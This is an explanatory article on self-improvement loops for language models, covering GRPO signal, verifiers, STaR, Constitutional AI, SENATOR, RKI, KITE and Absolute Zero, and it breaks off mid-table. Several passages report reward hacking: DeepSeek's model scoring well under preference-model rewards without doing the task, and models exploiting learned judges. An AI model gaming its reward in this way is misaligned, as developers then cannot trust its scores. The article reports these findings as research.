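# How AI models train on their own weak points, and how far they still depend on people

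## How a model can make its own training signal

A self-improvement loop is a cycle in which a model produces training material, some kind of judge marks it, and a training program updates the model on the marked material. The next cycle starts from the updated model. Most such loops for language models work on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers. People build these loops partly to save money. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) argue that expert-written training data is expensive and hard to scale up, and that human feedback may carry less information once a model comes close to human ability in a field. They define self-improvement as a process that runs without ongoing human labelling and in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. A loop can meet this definition and still rely on checkers,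 teacher models and automatic tests, all of which people may have built.

### Where people come in

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. In pre-training, a program goes through an enormous amount of text, most of it human writing, and adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. The resulting model can continue a text on almost any subject, but it may well continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Post-training then makes the model useful for tasks.

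People have traditionally supplied post-training with demonstrations, preference ratings and answer keys. A demonstration is a question with a good answer, which the model learns to imitate. A preference rating records which of two answers a person thinks is better. Developers train a second model to predict these choices and use its scores as a reward. This usually takes tens of thousands of ratings, according to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic. An answer key contains right answers that someone has written down, and a program compares the model's answers with them. Ratings and answer keys are both used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. A reward that comes from an automatic check rather than someone's opinion is called a verifiable reward.

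The Chinese company DeepSeek used all of these for its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that a first version learned only from answer keys, code tests and a reward for correct formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. So the company collected thousands of demonstrations in a readable, conversational style, and later added rewards from preference models for general questions. It used these only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the model scored well without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

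### The loop in five steps

Suppose a model adds two-digit numbers reliably but slips on three-digit sums that need carrying. A self-improvement loop could go like this.

1. Find a weakness. A program tests the model on many kinds of sum and records the solve rate, the share of attempts at a task that come out correct. Sums without carrying stand at 95%, sums with two carries at 25%.
2. Propose tasks. A proposer writes new sums of the weak kind, such as 478 + 356.
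3. Attempt them. A solver tries each sum several times and writes out its working. Of eight attempts at 478 + 356, two end in 834, which is right. Five end in 724, which is what comes of dropping both carries, and one ends in 734.
4. Judge the attempts. A verifier marks each one right or wrong.
5. Update the model. A training program changes the parameters so that working of the kind that led to 834 becomes more probable and the rest less so. The cycle then goes back to step 1.

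The proposer and solver are often the same model in two roles. Some systems also train the proposer, rewarding it for setting tasks of a useful difficulty. In simpler loops, people do the first two steps themselves by collecting a fixed set of problems.

### Why the tasks must be neither too easy nor too hard

A widely used rule for the fifth step is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO ("policy" is the technical word for the model in training). Older methods trained an extra network to estimate how good an attempt was, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task with each other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers therefore usually run GRPO with many more attempts per task. DeepSeek used 16 attempts for each question.

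A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the average from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then pushes the model toward the correct attempts and away from the wrong ones. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and every score is zero. The task then doesn't change the model, except through side terms unrelated to correctness.

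Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how the update from one task depends on the number of correct attempts. With k correct out of G, the update is the contrast between the correct and the wrong attempts, multiplied by √(k(G − k))/G. For eight attempts, that factor is 0.33 with one correct, 0.43 with two and 0.50 with four, then falls symmetrically to zero with eight.

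A task the model can sometimes solve may still produce eight failures by chance. If p is the true solve rate, the chance that a group of G attempts is unanimous is p^G + (1 − p)^G. Our sum, with its 25% solve rate, would give no signal about one time in ten. At a solve rate of 5% the chance is 66%, and at 50% it is under 1%.

Many problems in real training sets give no signal. Bay and Yearick studied Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with a record of how often Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, solved each one in 64 tries. With eight attempts per problem, 44% of the problems would yield no signal. With 64 attempts the figure is still 17%, and for 11% of the problems no number of attempts would help, because the model had solved them either every time or never. These figures are for one small model, and a stronger one would get no signal from a different part of the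 collection. In a simulation that started from the same spread of difficulty, the share of problems where all attempts succeeded or all failed climbed toward 100% as the simulated model mastered its tasks. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as training continues, and one solution is a proposer that keeps writing problems near the edge of the solver's ability.

Some developers instead discard unanimous groups and draw replacements, which required 3.5 times as much sampling in Bay and Yearick's simulation. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) gives the solver the opening of a reference solution to bring problems in the "dead zone" within reach, but this requires somebody to have the solution. The algebra is more certain than how much the dead zone harms training in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a strong correlation (r = −0.86) between the share of problems with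 no correct attempt and a model's relative performance. But weak models fail more problems whatever the reason for their weakness, so the correlation alone doesn't show that the dead zone holds them back. Large updates are also not always useful. A sum that the model gets right half the time produces the largest update, but may only teach the model something about that kind of sum.

### Who or what marks the answers

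Everything above assumes that the model's answers can be marked. The choice of verifier determines which subjects a loop can work on, and five kinds of verifier are in use.

| Verifier | How it marks 478 + 356 | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Computes the sum and compares | An exact answer, or tests for code | Passes wrong work that the tests miss |
| Proof checker | Checks each step of a formal proof that the sum is 834 | A statement in a formal language | Accepts a sound proof of the wrong statement |
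| Vote | Takes the solver's most common answer as right | Several attempts and no key | Rewards a common mistake |
| Model | Reads the working and gives a verdict or score | Grading instructions | Overlooks errors of a kind it makes itself |
| Person | Reads the working and decides | Time, money and expertise | Cannot keep up with the volume |

The vote is attractive because it needs no answer key, but it can reward a wrong answer. In the example, five of the eight attempts ended in 724, so the vote makes 724 the pseudo-label, an answer that training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. The two correct attempts now count as wrong. GRPO still has a mix of rewards to train on, and the model gets worse at carrying. The vote helps when the most common answer is right more often than a single attempt. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports such an advantage on three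 test sets.

A model can judge work that programs cannot, such as essays or advice, but it has a similar weakness. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on models that criticise their own output, and concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the blind spots of whatever produced the answer. If the error comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, self-criticism will not supply the missing fact. Using output from outside tools avoids this problem, but only in fields where an automatic check exists. DeepSeek did not use learned judges for its reasoning tasks because it had seen that models learn to exploit them during long training runs.

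### The generation–verification gap

The usual explanation for how a model can teach itself is that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. Someone who fumbles the addition in the running example can still verify 834 by subtracting 356 from it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage as the generation–verification gap, which is how much a model's accuracy on a task rises when it judges its own answers and discards the ones it rejects. In the running example, the accuracy is 25%. If the model rejects the 734 and three of the five 724s, two of the four remaining answers are right, so accuracy among them is 50% and the gap is 25 percentage points. One round of training on the filtered answers could raise the model's accuracy by roughly that much, provided the original answers vary and the updated model actually reproduces the filtered set.

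The gap varied by task and model size. On small Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8% outright and had a gap of 17 points, while versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer had almost no gap, even though checking a Sudoku seems easier than solving one. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every size. Song and colleagues think this is because a model that never learned a fact can neither state it nor check it.

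Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, complicate this last result. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and tested them throughout training. When a fact was half learned, the models could often confirm it but not yet state it, a gap that mostly closed later. The two findings are compatible. Davidson and colleagues mainly had models judge answers that came from outside, while Song and colleagues had models judge their own, and it may well be easier for a model to reject a planted falsehood than a mistake it has just made. Davidson and colleagues also found that after training on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too, which is a hazard for any loop that updates knowledge.

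Repeating the cycle uses up the gap. When Song and colleagues ran it several times on school mathematics, with no new problems and no outside checker, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 and 72 billion parameters. The chance that at least one of many attempts was right also fell, even as the average attempt improved. This narrowing toward a few repeated patterns is known as diversity collapse. It also hinders training with GRPO, which has nothing to compare when a solver always gives the same answer. The experiment did not test how far a loop can go with fresh tasks or a program as verifier.

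### Earlier loops

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started from random play and knew only the rules. It played against itself, the rules determined the winner, and training adjusted its network to predict the results and the moves its search favoured. Because its opponent used the same network, the two were always about equally strong, so the difficulty stayed suitable as AlphaZero improved. AlphaZero overtook the champion chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on more than 5,000 specialised chips, and then lost none of 100 games to it. But each type of game needed its own network, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out.

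Researchers later applied the same approach to mathematics, with a proof checker in place of the rules of chess. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which learns to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that a system including AlphaProof scored 28 of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, one short of a gold medal. Unlike chess, mathematics has no starting position that leads to every problem. AlphaProof's practice material began with about a million problems in ordinary language, which a model translated into Lean, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026).

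The early landmark for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, or *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave a model with 6 billion parameters a few worked examples and a large set of questions with answers but no working. The model wrote its own reasoning for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that reached the known answer, trained the model on it, and repeated the process. When the model failed a question, they showed it the answer and had it reason toward that, then trained it on the result as though the model had produced it without a hint. They also tested the method on addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums of one to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without working.

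Without the hints, the model stopped improving once it solved no new problems, which is the dead zone again. Multiple-choice questions were also a problem, because a guess among five options is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning passes the answer check. Zelikman and colleagues also suggested replacing the answer key with a majority vote, the idea behind several later systems. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) lists V-STaR and Quiet-STaR among STaR's direct successors. V-STaR also uses the wrong solutions, to train a verifier, and Quiet-STaR generates a little reasoning at every word. GRPO on answer keys, as in DeepSeek's model, keeps STaR's basic test of whether the reasoning reached the right answer and adds a push away from the failures.

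Constitutional AI applied the loop to judging whether a reply is harmful, a question with no answer key. Bai and colleagues wrote about ten principles in plain English. A model used them to criticise and rewrite its own replies, then trained on the rewritten versions. Next it compared pairs of replies by the same principles, and its choices replaced human ratings of harm. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to ones trained on human harm labels. The process still relied on people, who had rated replies for helpfulness and written many of the prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. The starting model had also been trained on human ratings. Model-made ratings have since spread to helpfulness. DeepSeek had one of its own models compare answers, and kept 66,000 pairs to train a preference model. Self-rewarding models go further by scoring their own answers as they train.

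### Four questions for any loop

Loops with the same five steps can depend on people to very different degrees, and the phrase "without human data" often applies to only one of the steps. Four questions help to tell these loops apart.

Even when a model writes every problem, people may choose the subject, the source texts or the test that the problems should resemble.

A training signal that a model makes for itself may still depend on people. If a program judges the answers, people may have written its tests. If a model judges them, the standards it applies come from earlier training, perhaps on human ratings.

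Human supervision in the broad sense covers the examples, labels, source texts, target tasks and grading rules that people supply, as well as their checks along the way and their decision to stop.

The point at which the gains stop also matters. A score that peaks in the third round and then falls suggests a fault in the tasks or the marking. If the score is still rising when the experiment ends, the researchers may have stopped only because they ran out of computing power.

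## SENATOR and Recursive Knowledge Improvement: finding and repairing gaps in factual knowledge

A program can't calculate whether a drug treats a disease the way it can calculate a sum, so a loop that repairs a model's factual knowledge needs an outside record of the facts. It also needs a way to find the facts the model lacks without testing every one. SENATOR (May 2025) and Recursive Knowledge Improvement (October 2026) each use a knowledge graph for both purposes.

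### Facts as a graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, each linking a starting point to an end point through a relation. *Repair Before Reinforce* (Fonseka and Jha, 2026) gives two medical examples: (diabetes mellitus, cause_of, gastroparesis) and (metoclopramide, treats, gastroparesis). Gastroparesis is a disorder in which the stomach empties too slowly, and metoclopramide is a drug. Because both triples end at gastroparesis, a program can follow them from diabetes to the drug. The path yields a question that needs both facts, such as which drug may help a diabetic patient whose stomach empties slowly.

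SENATOR works on SPOKE, a biomedical graph. Morris, Soman and colleagues assembled it from 41 databases of genes, drugs, diseases, foods and so on, and describe it in *The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)* (2023). They favoured experimental findings and gave low priority to claims that programs extract from papers. The version SENATOR used has more than 42 million nodes and 160 million links. The number of possible paths through a graph grows so quickly with its size that nobody could test a model on all of them.

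### How SENATOR finds weak spots

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Entropy Guided Agent for Detecting and Repairing Knowledge Deficiencies in LLMs*, first turn a triple into a sentence with a gap, such as "metoclopramide treats ___". The model's uncertainty about the fact is

I(u, ρ, v) = −log₂ P(v | u, ρ),

where P is the probability that the model gives to the right ending v after the start u and the relation ρ. A probability of 1/2 means one bit of uncertainty, and 1/16 means four bits. A high value doesn't always mean ignorance. Gastroparesis has several symptoms, and a model that knows five of them and gives each a probability of 20% scores 2.3 bits on every one. The value is also high when the graph is wrong and the model is right.

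The next step combines these uncertainties with the shape of the graph. Each thing u gets a weighted degree d_u, the sum of the uncertainties of the facts that link it to its neighbours. The sum of all the weighted degrees is vol(G), and the structural entropy of the graph is

H¹(G) = −Σ (d_u / vol(G)) · log₂(d_u / vol(G)), summed over all things u.

Suppose a graph holds the two facts above and a third, that gastroparesis causes nausea. The model is uncertain by 2 bits about the diabetes fact and by 1 bit about each of the others. Gastroparesis is in all three facts, so its weighted degree is 4. Diabetes has a weighted degree of 2, and metoclopramide and nausea have 1 each, for a total of 8. Gastroparesis and diabetes each contribute 0.5 bits to the entropy, and metoclopramide and nausea each contribute 0.375, for a total of 1.75 bits. SENATOR scores a path by adding the contributions of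 the entities on it. The path from diabetes through gastroparesis to nausea scores 1.375 and the path from metoclopramide to nausea scores 1.25, so the search ranks the path containing the fact the model is less certain about higher.

The score also favours entities with many links. Wei and colleagues intend this, because well-connected entities bear on more of the subject. But it means that a disease with 100 facts at 0.1 bits of uncertainty each counts as much as one with two facts at 5 bits each. If every uncertainty in the graph doubled, the entropy would stay the same, since the formula uses only shares of the total. So it can rank the parts of one graph, but it can't show how well a model knows medicine overall.

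Monte Carlo tree search decides which paths to score. AlphaZero used the same kind of search to choose its moves. SENATOR's search starts from a common disease and repeatedly chooses the link a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Q is the average score of earlier paths that took this link from the current position s, P is a prior probability, and N counts visits. The constant c sets the size of the bonus for rarely tried links. When the search reaches the edge of what it has explored, it adds the neighbouring things to its tree, follows random links to a fixed depth, and computes the structural entropy of the resulting path. It then updates Q with that score for every link it chose on the way. After many repetitions, it mostly follows links with high scores.

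For the highest-scoring paths, the model writes questions and answers using only the facts on the path. Wei and colleagues checked 501 question–answer pairs by hand and found that only 62% were valid. Eight pairs mentioned things from outside the path, and 98 had answers that the facts did not support. One path listed muscle pain as a side effect of diazepam, but the model wrote a question about a symptom that diazepam can treat. Wei and colleagues added format rules and a model-based check to filter out such pairs.

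A filter that compares answers with the graph can't catch problems in the graph itself. SPOKE links two diseases as resembling each other when papers mention them together unusually often. One example in SENATOR's writing instructions takes such a link at face value and asks for a symptom of "the disease that resembles thyroid gland carcinoma". A model that trains on many questions like this may learn a pattern in medical publishing as if it were a medical fact.

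### What SENATOR gained

Wei and colleagues tested two open models, Llama-3-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B. SENATOR produced 26,000 training examples for Llama and 128,000 for Qwen. Both models also trained on 514,000 existing medical instructions, so the fair comparison is with a model trained on those instructions alone. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Instructions only | With SENATOR data | Qwen2-7B | Instructions only | With SENATOR data |
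|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 55.5 | 54.4 | 58.3 | 54.7 | 59.1 | 59.7 |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical exams) | 52.2 | 50.1 | 53.6 | 53.4 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| PubMedQA (research abstracts) | 54.8 | 56.6 | 64.8 | 64.6 | 61.2 | 63.2 |
| GPQA, genetics | 20.0 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| GPQA, molecular biology | 29.0 | 25.9 | 32.7 | 36.4 | 35.8 | 40.1 |
| Average | 42.3 | 42.4 | 47.4 | 48.3 | 47.7 | 52.7 |

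Average scores rose by 5.07 points for Llama and 4.42 for Qwen over the original models, which the paper reports as relative gains of 11.98% and 9.15%. Llama improved broadly, but Qwen's gain depends heavily on the genetics test, where scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which suggests it has 40 questions. Compared with training Qwen on the instructions alone, adding SENATOR's data raised its genetics score by 17.5 points, or about seven questions. This accounts for 3.5 of the 5.1 points the data added to Qwen's average. On the two medical exams, the data added less than one point.

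It is also unclear how much the search for weak spots contributed. Each model still improved when trained on data written for the other model's gaps. Wei and colleagues think this is because the two models have similar gaps, which is plausible given how much their training texts overlap. But extra medical facts of any kind might also have helped, and the study would have needed a comparison with randomly chosen paths to rule this out. Scores were still rising with the amount of SENATOR data when the researchers reached the limit of their computing power.

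### Three causes of one wrong answer

SENATOR treats every weak spot the same way, by training the model on questions and answers about it. Suppose a man with long-standing diabetes feels full after a few bites and often vomits, and a scan shows that his stomach empties slowly. Metoclopramide might help him, but the model suggests an antacid.

The model may not have the fact at all. In that case, when asked for a gastroparesis drug, it can't pick metoclopramide from a list either, and it needs to read the fact, preferably in many different contexts. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that repeatedly rephrasing a small set of texts soon stops helping. Its method, EntiGraph, has a model write about the connections between things the texts mention. This turned 1.3 million tokens (pieces of words) into 455 million.

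Teaching a model facts it lacks through question-and-answer training can also damage what it already knows. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports an experiment in which accuracy on known facts left out of the training reached 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Accuracy did not fall when the training data contained no new facts. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the damage grows with the share of unknown facts.

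Or the model may have stored the fact but not always be able to recall it. It can pick metoclopramide from a list and complete a textbook sentence that begins with the drug's name, but it can't name the drug when the question starts from the disease. More copies of the same sentence would mostly strengthen recall from drug to disease, which already works. Practice questions that start from the disease, in varied wording, train recall in the direction that fails.

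Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that failure to recall stored facts is the main cause of factual errors in strong models. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article up to that point and had it supply the rest. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they could not reliably recall 26–34%. A model might have stored where the band Oasis played their first gig, for example, but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. With reasoning before answering, reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. Small models more often fail to store the facts at all. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 had failed to store 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter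 version. Models of the size that SENATOR trains therefore probably still lack many facts.

Finally, the model may recall the fact but not use it. It answers "Which drug treats gastroparesis?" correctly, but doesn't connect the man's symptoms with the disease. More training on the fact would then add nothing. The model needs worked cases that lead from the symptoms to the diagnosis to the drug.

### Why the weakness alone is not enough

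*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that a training rule needs more information than where a model fails. Let z be the state of the model's knowledge, and let A*(z) be the set of training methods that would help most in that state. Suppose the same weakness w can arise in two states, z and z′, and that A*(z) and A*(z′) have no method in common. A rule based only on w gives the same method in both states. That method can't belong to both sets, so in at least one state a better method exists. The argument applies to the three causes above if no single method is best for all of them.

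The proof doesn't show how much the worse choice reduces performance, and only experiments can measure that. If a mixture of texts, recall practice and worked cases did almost as well as the best method in every state, a developer could train on the mixture and skip the diagnosis.

### Recursive Knowledge Improvement

Jiang and colleagues' system, Recursive Knowledge Improvement (RKI), starts with source texts instead of a finished graph. The large model DeepSeek-V4-Pro extracts things and relations from the texts to form a graph, which RKI divides into small units, such as a single relation, a chain of facts or everything linked to one thing. RKI tests the model being trained on these units for recognition (choosing the right answer from a list), recall (filling a gap without a list), understanding, reasoning and application. It then estimates the model's knowledge, chooses training for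 the weak units, updates the model and tests it again.

This diagnosis is coarser than the example of the diabetic patient suggests. RKI tests each unit separately to find weaknesses, but it estimates the knowledge state as a single profile of the whole model and uses that profile to choose training for all the weak units. It also chooses from kinds of training that its designers specified, whereas some other systems let an autonomous agent diagnose the weaknesses and plan the training.

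The tests confirm that similar failures have different causes. When Qwen3-4B, the model in training, failed to recall a fact, it could still recognise it 37.8% of the time. Of the units where it failed an application question, it could neither recognise nor recall any of the related facts in 29.1%, and could recall all of them in 13.3%.

Jiang and colleagues compared RKI with six other ways of turning texts into training data, on two benchmarks. HotpotEval is a public set of 1,000 general-knowledge questions that require several facts. SafeInternalEval has 600 questions about a company's confidential safety and compliance documents. The strongest competitor on both was Self-QA, which turns texts into questions and answers. RKI scored 32.70 against Self-QA's 26.80 on HotpotEval, and 58.92 against 28.00 on SafeInternalEval. RKI's average lead was 18.41 points, but most of that came from SafeInternalEval,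 which outsiders can't repeat because the documents are confidential. Jiang and colleagues left SENATOR out of the comparison because it needs a curated graph.

Further experiments on SafeInternalEval help to explain the large lead.

| Training on SafeInternalEval | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 17.41 |
| Only practice in accessing facts | 23.17 |
| Knowledge state estimated once, then reused | 39.00 |
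| Only practice in using facts | 48.00 |
| All of RKI's training data at once | 50.50 |
| Training chosen by weakness alone | 53.75 |
| Full RKI | 58.92 |

Training once on all of RKI's data beat Self-QA by 22.5 points, and full RKI scored another 8.42 points higher. Almost three-quarters of RKI's lead over Self-QA on this benchmark therefore came from the training material, and the rest from choosing what to train on and when. The 8.42-point gap also measures how much skipping the diagnosis lowered the score, although full RKI had three rounds of training rather than one.

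The clearest evidence for using the knowledge state is that full RKI scored 5.17 points higher than the version given only the weaknesses. That difference is about 31 of the 600 questions, on one benchmark and with one small model, and is much smaller than the headline figure of 18.41. Estimating the state once and never updating it was worse than not using it, presumably because the system kept prescribing training for problems the model no longer had.

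An estimate can go out of date after a single update. Jiang and colleagues looked at units whose application questions the model failed both before and after the first update. In 57.1% of them, the pattern of recognition and recall had changed. The share of units in which the model could recall all the related facts rose from 12.2% to 40.9%, so this was not just random variation between tests. Many of these units now needed practice in using the facts, but someone looking only at the failed questions would conclude that the training had done nothing and might repeat it.

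### KITE and the edge of a model's knowledge

SENATOR looks for the facts a model is least sure of, whereas KITE, published in July 2026, excludes the most uncertain questions. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, argue that a model fails such questions mainly because of gaps in its pre-training, which post-training is unlikely to repair. They also found that training a model on material it generated can improve its strong skills and worsen its weak ones. On school mathematics, for example, Llama-3-8B became better at money problems and worse at algebra.

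KITE therefore first estimates which skills the model has mastered, using a method from educational testing. The model then writes 2,000 new questions aimed at its weak skills, with extra randomness in its choice of words to help prevent diversity collapse. It answers each question ten times, and KITE measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to answers with a higher probability under the model. The measure is −log tr(A²), where the matrix A records the weighted similarities between the answers. It is zero if all ten answers mean the same, and would reach log 10 if they were equally likely and completely different in meaning.

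KITE keeps questions between the 20th and 80th percentiles of this score. The reasoning is similar to that for using tasks of medium difficulty in GRPO, except that KITE selects by disagreement rather than correctness. If the model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, such as an antacid for every patient with gastroparesis, the question gets a low score and is usually dropped.

OpenAI's GPT-5 mini supplies checked answers for 500 of the remaining questions, and a fresh copy of the original model trains on everything collected so far. After five rounds, the average score on four mathematics and science benchmarks had risen by 1.8 to 2.1 points in each of five small models. Training only on the human-written starting data produced 47% to 62% of that gain, depending on the model, and KITE's questions added 0.7 to 1.0 point. In a longer run with one model, scores kept rising through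 nine rounds but levelled off. Luo and colleagues consider the gains most reliable on school mathematics and claim no significant improvement on GPQA, the hardest science test. KITE therefore offers little evidence about repairing factual knowledge, but it does suggest that a self-improvement loop may work better if it leaves some gaps to pre-training.

### What people supplied

People have to supply the facts and the tests for all of these systems, but they don't have to label the practice questions.

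| | SENATOR | RKI | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | 41 biomedical databases | Encyclopedia passages and company documents | Human-written training questions and GPT-5 mini |
| Basis of the graph | Existing links in the databases | DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reading of the texts | No graph |
| Final test | Medical exams and expert-written questions | Public questions, and company questions that people wrote and reviewed | Public mathematics and science questions |
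| Gains at the end | Still rising with more data | Still rising after three updates | Levelling off by the ninth round |

Human work is most visible in SENATOR. Experts maintain the databases behind SPOKE, according to *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records*, and the medical instructions include about 100,000 examples from conversations between doctors and patients. RKI needs less preparation because a model builds the graph, but a model can misread a text. Fonseka and Jha also used an automatically extracted graph, and had a model review the facts that still caused errors after training. Their system wrote new practice questions for the sound facts and set the faulty ones aside. Accuracy on single-fact questions then reached 100%, though only on the facts that remained.

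### Gaps that the source texts do not cover

SENATOR and RKI can't find a gap in a subject that their sources leave out, because they can test a model only on facts in the graph. If a new drug for gastroparesis were missing from SPOKE, SENATOR would never test a model on it. To guard against invented facts, SENATOR discards questions that mention anything from outside the path, and RKI's instructions for building the graph forbid facts from outside the source text. Both methods can still test new combinations of the facts in the graph. Fonseka and Jha trained models on questions with short chains of facts and improved the models' results on chains of three to five.

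A model that writes its own questions has no such boundary, but it is bad at identifying what it doesn't know. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs for ones similar to those on which a model has already made mistakes. For the same budget, it found 40.7 times as many errors as a method that relied on a model's own knowledge to invent tests. The ratio is rough because one method counted paragraphs and the other counted tasks, but that mismatch can't explain such a large difference. Searching a wider source helps, though this system can only find gaps in knowledge that Wikipedia covers.

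Another option is to treat thin parts of the graph as a sign that something is missing. *Enhancing Metacognitive AI* (Askin, Hadar and Conway-Smith, 2026) describes MetaKGEnrich, a system in which a program looks for things with few or weak connections, GPT-4o writes questions about them, and a web search supplies text to fill the gaps. Another model judged the answers better after this process for 75 of 90 test questions. The system did not retrain the model. Since each graph started with a single snippet from the web, almost any additional text might have helped. The system also counts a thing as poorly connected if it scores at or below the median, so at least half the things in any graph qualify, however complete the graph is.

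## Absolute Zero: self-made tasks checked by running code

A computer can find out what a program returns for a given input by running it, whereas the medical facts that SENATOR tests have to be checked against an outside record. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) builds a self-improvement loop on this kind of check, in a system called the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR, May 2025). One language model writes small Python programs, turns them into puzzles and tries to solve them. It trains on the results both as puzzle-setter and as solver, using no questions or answers written by people.

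### One program, three tasks

Every AZR task starts from a program, an input and the output that Python computes. Take this program:

```python
def f(numbers):
    odd = [n for n in numbers if n % 2 == 1]
    return 2 * sum(odd)
```

One example program keeps the odd numbers in a list, adds them up and doubles the total. For the input [3, 4, 5], it drops the 4 and returns 16. AZR hides the program, the input or the output, and the solver has to work out the missing part.

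In deduction, the solver gets the program and the input [3, 4, 5] and must predict the output. It can't run the program, so it has to work through the steps in writing.

In abduction, the solver sees the program and the output 16 and must find an input that produces it. The answer [1, 7] is correct even though the proposer used a different list, because Python runs the program on the solver's input and compares only the outputs. The answer [8] would be wrong because the program would drop the 8 and return 0.

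In induction, the solver has to write the program. It sees several inputs with their outputs, plus a short message from the proposer, such as "ignore the even numbers". The message is there because infinitely many programs fit any handful of examples. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the proposer wrote ten inputs and the solver saw five. Python also tests the solver's program on the hidden inputs, so a program that only lists the five known answers fails.

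### How the proposer earns its reward

Before any training, the model writes 256 starter examples, starting from one program that returns its input unchanged. At each later step, the proposer receives six earlier examples and an instruction to write something different. For induction tasks, it takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a message. Python runs each proposal and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module, or gives different outputs on two runs.

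The solver attempts each accepted task eight times, which gives an estimate of the solve rate r. The proposer's reward is

- 0 if r = 0 or r = 1,
- 1 − r otherwise.

A task that the solver never gets right in eight attempts earns a reward of 0. Two successes earn 0.75, six earn 0.25, and eight earn 0. The highest reward, 0.875, goes to a task that the solver gets right exactly once. The rule therefore favours the hardest tasks that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

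The paper's description fits better when we account for chance. The solver will usually fail all eight attempts at a task with a true solve rate of 5%, and the proposer then earns no reward. If p is the true solve rate, the average reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, where the second term removes the cases with no success. This average is 0.29 at a solve rate of 5%, peaks at about 0.65 at 26%, and falls to 0.50 at 50%. Over many tasks, the proposer therefore earns the most from those the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. With 64 attempts per task instead of eight, the peak would move to about 6%.

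The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for one in the wrong format. AZR compares each response with the average for its role and task type, which gives six averages in all, and divides the difference by the standard deviation for that group. GRPO instead compares attempts at the same task. Suppose the solver gets half of a batch of deduction tasks right, all in the correct format. After AZR's adjustment, every correct answer scores +1 and every wrong one −1, even if the correct answer is to a task that the solver never fails. Such easy tasks would have no effect under GRPO, but in AZR they reinforce what the model already does, so AZR relies on the proposer's reward to keep them rare.

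### What the training achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained several open models, mostly for 500 steps or fewer, and tested them on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks. In the table, "Coder" marks versions of Qwen2.5 that Alibaba had trained further on code. The overall score is the average of the coding average and the mathematics average.

| Starting model | Overall before | Overall after | Gain in coding | Gain in mathematics |
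|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
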